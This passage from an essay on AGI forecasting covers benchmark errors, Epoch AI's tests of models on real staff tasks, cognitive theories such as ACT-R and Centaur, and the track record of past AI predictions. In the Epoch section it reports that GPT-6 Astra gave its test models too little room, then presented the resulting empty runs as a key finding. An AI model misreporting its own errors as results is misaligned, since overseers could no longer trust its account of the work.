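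Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across the 18 models, mostly because a model misjudged a position or direction, or miscounted objects. Much of what a robot has to do is judge where things are. More reasoning helped little with the visual errors. When the researchers reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its strict score fell by 42 points in mathematics and algorithms but only three in vision. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people, also found consistent weaknesses.

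People were most accurate on the visual questions and least accurate on mathematics and algorithms, while the models showed the reverse order. This looks like Moravec's paradox, but Narayanan's objection to the paradox applies here too, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed and so left out the visual questions that every model gets right.

One type of error does fit the sceptic's view that the model repeats what it has learned. In 8% of wrong answers, the model overlooked a change to a familiar question and answered the familiar version, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition was different.

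### Epoch AI's own work

Even hard exam questions are very different from the work people do in a job, so Epoch AI tested models on tasks its own staff do, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Graders checked the results against the requirements an employee's work would have to meet, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

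Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that this is still a failure, because someone would have had to reject or revise every piece of work. The models may also be less than 65% of the way to doing the job, since they may have met the easier requirements first. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

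Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise with newer models in November. No model met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2's work scored 82% on average and GPT-6.2 Astra's 65%, even though the two models are roughly equal on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. The models tended to settle for their first attempt, struggled to pick out the main findings, and preferred their own output to better human work.

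The tests come from a single research organisation, so they are weak evidence about other jobs, such as accountancy or nursing. The lack of any passes is also partly due to how Epoch chose the tasks. It removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks once models can do them, models will keep failing the test even as people do less of the work.

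*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) reports a similar mix of expertise and poor judgement. Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, asked the model Fable 5.2 to turn a small USB keyboard with no public instructions into a games console. It worked out how to control the keys and wrote six games on the first try. It also recreated a famously difficult 1941 literature course, with material on 35 major works, but Mollick found the first version dull and called it "a brutal slog". The model fixed such problems in minutes once he pointed them out, but it had not noticed them itself. Because Mollick chose the tasks, the results are better evidence of what the model can do than of how often it succeeds.

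### Generality as a matter of degree

One model can prove theorems in unrelated fields, learn games without instructions and write passable research reports, so "task-specific" is the wrong description of these models. But the same model can misread a neon sign or mistake its own error for a discovery, so it isn't as general as a person either. On Mason's map of all possible tasks, a chess program covers a dot, a warehouse robot covers a small patch, and a leading language model covers a very large area with holes in it.

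Different models fall short in different areas. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on Epoch's mathematics index, higher than any other model at the time, but 164 on the software index, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. Models also differ in how long a task they can complete, which researchers measure with time horizons.

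This unevenness makes it hard to give AGI a single arrival date. Suppose that by 2028 AI matches people in nine of the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues list, but doesn't match them in the tenth, storing long-term memories, until 2040. Someone who counts an average of 90% as AGI would say it arrived in 2028 or earlier, while someone who requires every ability would say 2040, even if they agreed on what every model could do each year.

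Forecasters' definitions differ in much the same way. AGI as LEAP defines it could arrive while models still failed at one in ten non-physical tasks, but a single persistent weakness in vision or judgement could delay HLMI for years.

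## Whether a theory of human cognition exists and is needed

The sceptic also claims that nobody has a theory of how human thinking works, and that engineers would need one to build a machine with general intelligence. Neither claim supports the sceptic's conclusion without the other.

### What a theory would have to do

Psychologists have good theories of many small parts of the mind. Prospect theory, for example, describes how people choose between gambles but not how they learn, plan or explore, as Binz, Akata and colleagues point out in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). Allen Newell, a founder of both AI and cognitive psychology, argued in 1973 that such piecemeal work would never produce an understanding of the mind, and called for unified theories instead.

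A unified theory would have to predict what people do across many tasks, including tasks the theorist had not seen. It would also have to explain the behaviour by a mechanism and account for how people acquire their abilities. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) add in *Not Even Wrong* that a theory has to rule some behaviour out. No serious theory of memory, for instance, allows people to remember long lists of words better than short ones. A model that could fit any result would not explain the results people actually produce.

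### ACT-R and Soar

Newell's successors have spent decades working on cognitive architectures, which are computer programs that combine a fixed set of mechanisms, such as memory and decision-making, with the knowledge each task requires. The best known are Soar, which Newell helped create, and ACT-R, which the psychologist John Anderson developed.

ACT-R can make precise predictions, and its account of the fan effect is a standard example. People memorise sentences that each put a person in a place, such as "A hippie is in the park", and then judge whether a sentence they are shown is one they learned. The more facts they learned about the hippie or the park, the longer they take. In a classic experiment, they took about 1.2 seconds when they knew one fact about each, and about 50 milliseconds longer for each additional fact.

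In ACT-R, every stored fact has a level of activation, and a more active fact comes to mind faster. The words "hippie" and "park" both pass activation to the facts that contain them, but a word that appears in many facts passes less to each. *The Interference Gap* (2026) gives the strength of the link as *S* − ln(*f*), where *S* is a constant and *f* is the number of facts that contain the word. The model divides a fixed amount of attention equally among the cues, as the *ACT-R Tutorial* (2005) explains, so the person and the place each get half. The activation of the whole sentence is then

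$$A = B + \tfrac{1}{2}(S - \ln p) + \tfrac{1}{2}(S - \ln l)$$

where *p* is the number of facts about the person, *l* is the number about the place, and *B* reflects how recently and how often someone studied the sentence. Retrieval time falls exponentially as activation rises, so the total response time is

$$T = I + F e^{-A} = I + k\sqrt{p\,l}$$

Here *I* is the time needed to read the sentence and press a button, *F* converts activation into time, and *k* combines all the constants. Setting *I* to 1.1 seconds and *k* to 0.1 seconds roughly reproduces the averages above.

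| Facts about the person | Facts about the place | Predicted time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.20 s |
| 1 | 3 | 1.27 s |
| 2 | 2 | 1.30 s |
| 3 | 3 | 1.40 s |

The numbers in each of the two middle rows add up to four, but the model predicts a faster response when they are uneven. Experiments support this, since people's speed depends mainly on the word with fewer facts attached to it. Few people would guess this from common sense, but it follows from the mechanism.

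The mechanism has been tested much less outside the laboratory. *On the limits of spreading activation in ACT-R* (Fisher, Fegley and colleagues) reports that the model works well when each word has one to four facts, but that little is known about its predictions on a realistic scale. With the constants above, the model predicts that someone who knew 400 facts about their sister and 400 about their kitchen would need about 40 seconds to recognise that the sister was in the kitchen. ACT-R gives well-practised facts a higher base activation, which would shorten the time, but nobody has shown that it would shorten it by the right amount.

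ACT-R doesn't fully explain some results, even on a small scale. Pyke, Rutledge-Taylor and Lang found a form of interference between memories that it could not account for. Jäger and Vasishth compared an ACT-R model of how people understand sentences with a large body of reading studies, and the model matched the results only partly.

*Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition* (2026) describes a Soar model that produces the fan effect by taking extra decision cycles when several memories match the sentence. The modeller has to arrange for this delay, whereas in ACT-R it follows from how memory works in general. This problem is common with architectures because people write the knowledge for each new task, so a good fit may owe as much to the modeller as to the theory. It is also hard to say exactly what the theory is. *Understanding ACT-R* (2013) argues that no single text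 defines ACT-R completely, and that important parts change from one publication to the next without explanation.

### What the architectures have in common

The Common Model of Cognition is an attempt to write down what researchers in this tradition agree on. Its central working memory is connected to perception, movement and two long-term memories, one for facts and one for skills. The model also includes sixteen assumptions about how these parts work, according to *Mapping Neural Theories of Consciousness onto the Common Model of Cognition* (2025).

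There is some evidence for this arrangement in the brain. *Towards a Predictive Processing Implementation of the Common Model of Cognition* (2021) cites brain scans of 200 people doing seven tasks, in which activity across brain areas was correlated in ways that fit the model. But the model is too general to predict what any of those people would do next. *A Proposal for Extending the Common Model of Cognition to Emotion* (2024) calls it "radically incomplete, and not directly executable", meaning nobody can run it as a program. Researchers have not agreed on how to include emotion in it.

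Predictive processing is a more ambitious idea. On this view, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and uses the errors to correct itself. This offers a single account of perception and learning, because the same errors change both what someone perceives now and how they predict in future. Its weakness is flexibility, because the brain can deal with an error by revising the prediction, by moving so that the prediction comes true, or by treating the error as noise, so a theorist can usually find an explanation after the fact. The idea is compatible with the Common Model, and the 2021 paper proposes building the model's parts from predictive networks.

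Global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness, holds that many specialised processes run in the brain at once, and that a person becomes aware of something when the brain broadcasts it to all of them. Supporters of this theory and of a rival, integrated information theory, agreed in advance on experiments that could count against either. They recorded the brain activity of 256 people who were looking at images, and Nature published the results in 2025. Global workspace theory predicted a burst of activity when an image appeared and another when it disappeared, but the researchers mostly did not find the second burst. One of the rival theory's main predictions also failed. Few theories of the mind have been tested this strictly. Even if global workspace theory had passed, it would not explain how a person who is aware of a chessboard chooses a move.

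### Centaur

Binz and colleagues started from data instead of a mechanism. They collected 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people had made more than 10 million choices, and wrote each experiment out in plain English. In a typical experiment, a person chooses repeatedly between two slot machines and sees how many points each choice earns. To build their model, Centaur, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1, Meta's 70-billion-parameter language model, to predict each person's next choice. They left the original parameters unchanged and trained a small set of new ones, equal to 0.15% of the total, which took about five days on one AI chip.

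The researchers trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants in each experiment, then tested it on the remaining participants and on other experiments that were not in the training data. They scored each model by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to people's actual choices. The table converts these averages back into probabilities.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Specialised psychological model |
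|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three options instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | None available |

Centaur outperformed the specialised models in all but one of the experiments for which the researchers had such a model. It also transferred to new tasks, although the task with three options was not very far from its training data, which included tasks with two options and with more than three. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the specialised models. Psychologists usually fit them to each person separately, as Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, but here the models had to predict the behaviour of people they had not been fitted to.

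Centaur's internal activity predicted brain scans better than Llama's did, even though Centaur was not trained on scans. If a theory of human cognition only had to predict behaviour across tasks, Centaur would be the best candidate so far.

### Whether Centaur explains anything

Many cognitive scientists replied that a model can predict behaviour without explaining it. *Centaur: A model without a theory*, by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, objects that the model has none of the basic limits of a human mind. Science (2025) reported that in Bowers's tests Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven, and could be made to give reaction times of one millisecond. Bowers compared it to a digital clock, which can show the same time as an analogue clock although the two work differently inside.

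A model can also predict people well without behaving like them. Suppose a person chooses slot machine A 50 times, notices that it has stopped paying, and chooses B another 50 times. A rule that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be wrong only once after the first choice. If the same rule plays by itself, it will repeat its first choice forever. Namazova and colleagues ran Centaur by itself on a similar task, in which the better machine changed halfway through. Centaur's choices shifted only weakly after the change, and in some runs it never switched. Llama without the fine-tuning predicted less accurately but behaved more naturally.

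Binz and colleagues had also run some tests of this kind. In one slot-machine task, Centaur earned about as many points as people did, averaging 54.1 to their 52.8. Namazova and colleagues used the same task and found that Centaur did not reproduce the effect psychologists designed the task to measure, which is that people explore more when they have more choices left. Both results can be true because two players can reach the same score in different ways.

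Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur used its instructions. They took the four tasks on which it did best and replaced the instructions with one to press J every time. A model that followed the new instruction would have predicted people's choices badly, but Centaur still outperformed the specialised models on all four tasks. On two of them, it did so even when the researchers removed everything except the list of earlier choices. It evidently gets much of its accuracy from patterns in the choices themselves, such as how often people repeat one. It predicted best with the original text, so it also uses the context to some extent.

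Orr and colleagues make the most fundamental objection. Centaur could probably learn to fit any data with a regular pattern, even a pattern people never show, such as memories that grow clearer with time, so it does not rule out behaviour that is impossible for humans. They call Centaur a model of behaviour without cognition.

A model that predicts behaviour without explaining it can still help researchers find an explanation. Binz and colleagues showed this with an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. They used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to describe the participants' strategy. According to its description, people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. Written as a formula, this strategy fitted the data better than the strategies in the original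 study, but much worse than Centaur. The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted correctly and the formula did not. In all of them, people had sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. A weighted average of the two rules, which is easy to understand, fitted the data as well as Centaur did.

This is a real explanation, but only of one small decision. *Centaur* (2024), the preprint of the same work, acknowledges that no single model captures the whole human mind, and the published version leaves a unified theory to future research. The sceptic is therefore right that no full theory of human cognition exists. Psychologists have a precise account of the fan effect, an outline that many of them accept, and a model that predicts choices in experiments, but nothing that does all three things a unified theory should.

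### Building without understanding

The case for needing a theory rests on the intuition that designers must understand what they build. A watchmaker has to know how a watch works, and a mind is far more complicated. Winfield makes the same point in his remark about the marble and the cathedral, that more computing power does not supply a plan.

Evolution produced human intelligence without a theory of cognition, so such a theory is not necessary in principle. Evolution is weaker evidence about how long it takes to produce intelligence without a theory. It needed hundreds of millions of years of animal life, and we could only be asking the question on a planet where it had succeeded, however unlikely that was.

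Early flight is an example closer to engineering. The Wright brothers flew in 1903 without a complete theory of how birds stay up, and before aerodynamics could properly explain the lift of their own wings. They took from birds the idea of twisting the wings to control roll, but learned most of what they needed from experiments. When their gliders produced less lift than the published figures implied, they built a wind tunnel and tested about 200 small wings. They needed to know a great deal about wings, and a sceptic can reasonably say that AI researchers need similar knowledge of their own systems. Researchers have some, from experiments on how training methods, data and computing power affect performance. A theory of human cognition would correspond to a theory of how birds fly, which the Wrights did not need.

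Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, goes further and argues that attempts to build in human thinking have held the field back. Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, gives four examples:

- **Chess.** Researchers tried to program a human understanding of the game, but the computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search.
- **Go.** The same thing happened 20 years later, with search and learning from games that the program played against itself.
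- **Speech recognition.** In the 1970s, statistical methods did better than programs that used knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract.
- **Vision.** Researchers once programmed computers to look for edges and simple shapes. Neural networks that learn from images have replaced those methods.

In each case, Sutton says, building in human knowledge helped at first but then reached a limit, while general methods kept improving as computers became cheaper. He concludes that the contents of minds are too complex to write down, and that researchers should build systems that can discover this complexity themselves.

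Sutton chose examples that support this, and all four are single tasks on which success is easy to measure. The general methods also contain some human design. Vision networks, for instance, are designed on the assumption that an object looks much the same wherever it is in the picture. Today's language models learn from text that people wrote, so they take in human knowledge that nobody programmed. The examples are still a serious problem for the sceptic, because experts in each field had the same intuition that they needed to understand the human method, and they were wrong.

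Systems now also generalise in ways that their makers cannot explain. Generalist AI does not know why GEN-1.5 can learn from one demonstration. Centaur is another example. Orr and colleagues calculate that it has about 7,000 parameters for every choice in its training data. In older statistics, a model with that many would be expected to memorise the data and fail on anything new. Binz and colleagues trained only about ten parameters per choice, but even that is many, and Centaur still transferred to new tasks. In neuroscience, The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding* observes that researchers who train a network to imitate the brain can end up understanding neither the brain nor the network.

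Researchers built machines that handle chess, speech and vision without a theory of human cognition, which sceptics had said would be necessary. Language models now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove, also without any theory of how mathematicians think. No machine yet matches people at everything, so a theory may still be needed for whatever remains.

### An argument that learning cannot be enough

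Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the most rigorous case for the sceptic in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that human thinking is a form of computation, so a machine could do it in principle. But they argue that nobody can find the right program by learning from data, because the search is intractable, meaning that the time needed grows explosively with the size of the problem. For a problem of size 100, a method that needs *n*³ steps takes a million steps, while one that needs 2ⁿ takes about 10³⁰, which would occupy a computer doing a billion billion steps a second for 40,000 years.

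They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data on what people do in different situations, and who can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented. She does not even have to build a very good imitation of a person. Suppose that people might show *h* of the *b* possible behaviours in any given situation. The probability *P* that her program chooses one of those *h* only has to satisfy

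$$P \ge \frac{h}{b} + \epsilon$$

The fraction is the success rate of random guessing, and ε is a small margin above it. If there are ten possible behaviours and people would show two of them, guessing succeeds 20% of the time, so a program that reliably reached 21% would pass. Dr. Ingenia's method also needs only a modest chance of finding such a program.

The proof that this is intractable goes as follows:

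1. Take a different problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies strings of ones and zeros, each with a label of 0 or 1, and promises that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to say which.
2. An earlier theorem, by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara, shows that this problem is intractable.
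3. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method that always met her goal. Give it the labelled strings, as if the strings were situations and the labels were human behaviour.
4. Test the program it produces on new strings, and repeat the whole process enough times to make a mistake unlikely.
5. If the best program does clearly better than a coin, a perfect program must exist. If it doesn't, none exists.
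6. The fast learning method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's theorem. So no such method exists.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, and can be no more than a "decoy". They expect such systems to look human in casual tests but fail rigorous ones. Centaur predicts people's behavior better than chance, but this does not contradict the theorem, which concerns how the difficulty grows as situations become more complex. The situations in Centaur's experiments are very simple.

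Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the mistake in the third step. Dr. Ingenia's data are supposed to describe human behaviour, but the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance can follow almost any pattern. A method that learned human behaviour very well might fail on these strings, and then there would be no contradiction. The proof shows that no fast method can learn every pattern for which a fast program exists, which computer scientists already knew. It does not show that human behaviour is too hard for a fast method to learn.

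Guerzhoy illustrates this by replacing "human behaviour" with "the right label for a photograph". The rest of the proof stays the same, so it would also show that computers cannot learn to recognise the images in ImageNet, a well-known collection of photographs, though they have done so since 2012. It would even show that a computer cannot learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

The reply seems to defeat the proof as it stands. Real data have structure, and a learning method can use it, as vision networks do with photographs. Children also learn to behave like people from a few years of examples, helped by a brain that evolution has prepared for this. To repair the proof, someone would have to define human behaviour mathematically and show that its particular structure makes it hard to learn. Guerzhoy does not claim that this is impossible, and acknowledges that nobody has proved the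 opposite either.

The theorem also does not cover every kind of AGI. Dr. Ingenia's program has to behave as people do, whereas forecasters' definitions require a machine to do people's work at least as well as people do. A machine that proves a theorem no human could prove is not imitating human behaviour, so even if the proof about Dr. Ingenia's program were correct, it would not rule out AGI of this kind.

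In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) reach a similar conclusion from physics. They argue that AGI is impossible because human beings are complex systems whose behaviour no mathematical model can capture. They also dismiss rising test scores, partly because the answers may have been in the training data. Their argument from physics assumes that an intelligent machine needs an accurate model of a person or of an open-ended world. People have no such model either, and cope by noticing their mistakes and adjusting. Leaked answers are a reasonable concern with many tests, but they cannot explain AI proofs of statements that nobody had proved before.

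### How a missing theory affects forecasts

The lack of a theory matters more for predicting general machine intelligence than for building it. The Wright brothers measured the lift and drag of their wings, which let them calculate before their first powered flight that they would need an engine of about eight horsepower. They then built one that produced twelve. Without a theory of cognition, nobody can calculate what general machine intelligence still needs, or how much of it.

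Tests of general ability do not fill this gap. GPT-5 scored 57% on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, but that score does not show whether the other 43% would take a year or need several new ideas. Nor can researchers use error curves like Generalist AI's to predict which tasks a model will be able to do.

A theory of cognition might show that today's methods lack something essential, which would justify a distant date for general machine intelligence, or that they need only more data and computing power, which would justify a near one. Without such a theory, sceptics cannot conclude that general machine intelligence is far off just because nobody understands the mind, and Hassabis cannot derive a date within three years from an understanding of the mind.

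## How past forecasts of human-level AI have fared

People have forecast human-level AI since the 1950s, relying mostly on judgement because they have no theory to calculate from. Many of the predicted dates have passed without human-level AI arriving, and sceptics often cite these failures as a reason to distrust today's forecasts.

### Simon, Minsky and the early optimists

In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that a computer would "be the world's chess champion" within ten years, but it took 40. His most quoted forecast is that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". The usual date for it is 1965, as in the wiki list *Timeline of AI timelines*, but Muehlhauser (2016), who read many early predictions in their original context for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960. Either way, the twenty years ended in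 the 1980s, when machines were nowhere near that ability.

Marvin Minsky was vaguer, saying in 1961 that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". He was 33 then, and died in 2016. In 1967 he was convinced that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". The mathematician I. J. Good gave specific years and had to push them back. In 1962 he guessed that machines would be tackling the hardest problems in science by 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine cleverer than any human in 1994, give or take ten years.

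Muehlhauser examined whether people had really overhyped AI throughout its history. He concluded that the hype peaked between 1956 and about 1973, and that later writers have exaggerated even the hype of that period. Simon's forecast, for example, comes from a passage about which jobs people would keep. Simon expected them to keep the work at which machines had the smallest advantage over people, such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. He evidently foresaw that machines would struggle in rough physical surroundings, although he still thought they would be technically capable of the work.

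The most extreme quotation may have been invented. In 1970 Life magazine reported that Minsky expected "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and another researcher said many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context. The article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". John McCarthy, another founder of the field, told a reporter in 1977 that AI still needed conceptual breakthroughs and would take "five to 500 years".

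Experts as a group were more cautious than the famous quotations suggest. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% after more than 50 years. The 50 years ended in 2022 without human-level AI, so the largest and most cautious group was right.

After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The AI boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to one narrow job. One, R1, configured customers' computer orders and was saving its owner an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. At a panel in 1984, researchers worried about inflated expectations introduced the term "AI winter" to warn of a collapse. Muehlhauser examined a collection of forecasts that includes only three individual predictions of human-level AI made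 between 1971 and 1992. The notorious failed forecasts therefore come mostly from a few founders of the field over about 15 years, and are weak evidence that experts are always too optimistic.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a sceptic of the time, did much better. He argued in 1965 that the AI methods of the day would not lead to general intelligence, and Muehlhauser found his critique largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. However, Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer running the hand-written rules of 1960s AI. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was more careful, suggesting in 1961 that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a new type of machine, in which groups of components perform a function together. That is a fair description of a neural network. Dreyfus and Shannon both saw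 what was wrong with the existing methods, but they could not predict from this when better ones would arrive.

### Always twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested the old joke that human-level AI is always 20 years away. They used a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. They reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, or the year given a 50% chance if there was one. They also labelled each forecaster as an expert or a non-expert.

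The joke that human-level AI is always 20 years away has some truth in it. Of the 62 expert predictions Armstrong and Sotala examined, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). A cynical explanation is that forecasters who choose 20 years can claim their work is important and still retire before they are proved wrong. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes-Garreau law, which holds that experts predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. They found little support for it, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

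Forecasters can keep pushing back a date without being mistaken. If a breakthrough had a 3.4% chance of happening each year, the median forecast date would stay 20 years away until it happened.

Armstrong and Sotala also found that the 15 predictions whose dates had already passed looked much like the rest, and took this as a sign that newer forecasts shared the same errors. This comparison is weaker than it seems, because human-level AI had not arrived by 2012, so every prediction that had come due was bound to be too early. Predictions that AI would take a century could not yet be tested, and no one can tell whether a forecast was too pessimistic until AI arrives.

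The best-known conclusion of Armstrong and Sotala (2012) was that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this to a spreadsheet mistake, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. Sotala (2016), under the same title, explains that the mistake came from a misunderstanding about what his data codes meant. Grace could find it because Armstrong and Sotala had published their data. The correction removes a reason to doubt that experts predict AI dates better than non-experts, but it does not show that they do.

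The finding that forecasters disagree widely still stands. Experts' forecasts were often 50 years apart, so many must be badly wrong, even if their average is useful. The database is also a poor sample of expert opinion. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 forecasts in a collection assembled for the same institute came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) estimates that groups selected for optimism give median dates around two decades too early, and that voluntary public statements give dates up to a decade earlier than survey answers do.

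Armstrong and Sotala give a better reason to doubt exact dates, one that does not depend on the database. People can predict fairly well when steady work will produce a result, such as a finished video game, but not when somebody will have a new idea. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, and they suggested that the long time it had gone unsolved hinted that it was probably not about to be solved. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it with the company's AI models 14 years later, in November 2026.

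### Scoring forecasts of nearer events

Forecasts of nearer and more specific events are easier to check. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here *N* is the number of forecasts, *p* is the probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Three forecasts from a 2016 survey of AI researchers illustrate the calculation:

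| Milestone, by early 2023 | Forecast | Happened? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| Fold laundry as well as humans | 50% | No | 0.25 |
| Write good Python code | 10% | Yes | 0.81 |

The average score is 0.36, where lower is better. Forecasting 50% every time would have scored 0.25, so the one bad miss on Python outweighs the excellent forecast about poker.

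The survey covered 32 such milestones. For each one, researchers estimated how many years it would be until there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that a leading laboratory could achieve it within a year if it tried. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the survey, pointed out that these answers would later show how reliable the experts were.

Levermore (2023), of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, did the scoring in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. He allowed a year for building the system and so checked what the median expert had forecast for the first five and a half years. By his count 10 of the 32 milestones had happened, and the experts had expected about nine. Their Brier score was 0.21. He then tested whether they would have done better if they had expected faster or slower progress across the board:

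| Change to every date | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times later | 0.27 |
| 1.2 times later | 0.25 |
| None | 0.21 |
| 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 |
| 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 |

The experts apparently judged the overall pace about right, although rounding exaggerates the pattern. Levermore rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability the experts had given. Thirteen milestones had a 10% date of exactly five years, so making every date 1.2 times later moved those dates past the cut-off, and the milestones' probabilities were rounded down to zero. If they had stayed at 10%, the score for that row would have been about 0.23.

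A score of 0.21 is not impressive in itself. Someone who gave every milestone a 31% chance, the share that came true, would have scored the same. Nobody knew that share in 2016, but a flat guess between 20% and 40% would have scored 0.23 or better. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) reports an average score of 0.146 for AI questions in a 2018–19 tournament on the forecasting website Metaculus. Those questions covered a year or so and may have been easier, so the two scores are only loosely comparable.

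The experts knew something about which milestones would come first. When Levermore shuffled their forecasts among the milestones at random, the score worsened to 0.31, though he tried only one shuffle. The experts' largest errors were on tasks a computer can do without a body. About 70% of the total penalty came from six such milestones that were scored as 10% forecasts but happened: making video from a photograph, transcribing speech, writing Python, explaining its own play in a game, and answering two kinds of difficult question. Rounding these forecasts to 10% makes the errors look worse than they were. A straight line between the experts' 10% and 50% dates for Python gives about 24% after five and a half years, which would cut the penalty for that milestone from 0.81 to less than 0.6.

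Levermore gives other reasons for caution. A laboratory may have been able to meet a milestone without doing so or announcing it, and his own judgements were partly subjective, so he is 90% confident that between 7 and 15 milestones were met. The wording of the questions also affected the forecasts. When asked for a year, respondents gave AI an even chance of writing a top-forty song within ten years, but when asked for the probability after ten years, they gave only 27.5%.

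### The same milestones in 2026

Ten years after the survey, the experts' order looks worse than their overall pace did in 2023.

| Milestone | Date for an even chance | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well as humans | Early 2022 | Robots fold some items well, but not a household's full range |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 2026 | Assembling furniture, a similar task, is still early research |
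| Win the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2051 | Very probably within reach |
| Prove and generate top theorems | 2066 | AI has proved theorems of this standard |

The experts expected machines to reach the laundry milestone about 30 years before the Putnam milestone and 45 years before the theorem milestone. Machines now prove results that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, but no robot on sale can reliably do a family's laundry. The theorem milestone also requires machines to come up with the theorems they prove. The 2026 results show this less clearly, because they mostly answered questions that mathematicians had already asked.

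The experts gave a robot an even chance of beating a human over five kilometres by 2026. That year a robot beat Usain Bolt's 100-metre record, which suggests that they were not far wrong about running, although the distance was much shorter. They were more clearly too optimistic about tasks that require hands.

The experts seem to have ranked these tasks by how hard they are for people, the mistake that Moravec's paradox warns against.

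### Forecasts that were too slow

The most careful forecasts of the early 2020s also underestimated AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people spent four months forecasting risks from AI, disease, nuclear war and climate change. Some were experts, and others were superforecasters, people with a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts. Participants revised their forecasts in teams and could win prizes for well-argued explanations (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*).

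The superforecasters' median date for "advanced AI" was 2060, and the experts' was 2046. The term meant a single system that could pass for human in a two-hour interrogation, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems like those in job interviews, and learn a difficult Atari game in at most 100 hours of play.

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, including four about AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, and the table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

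| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

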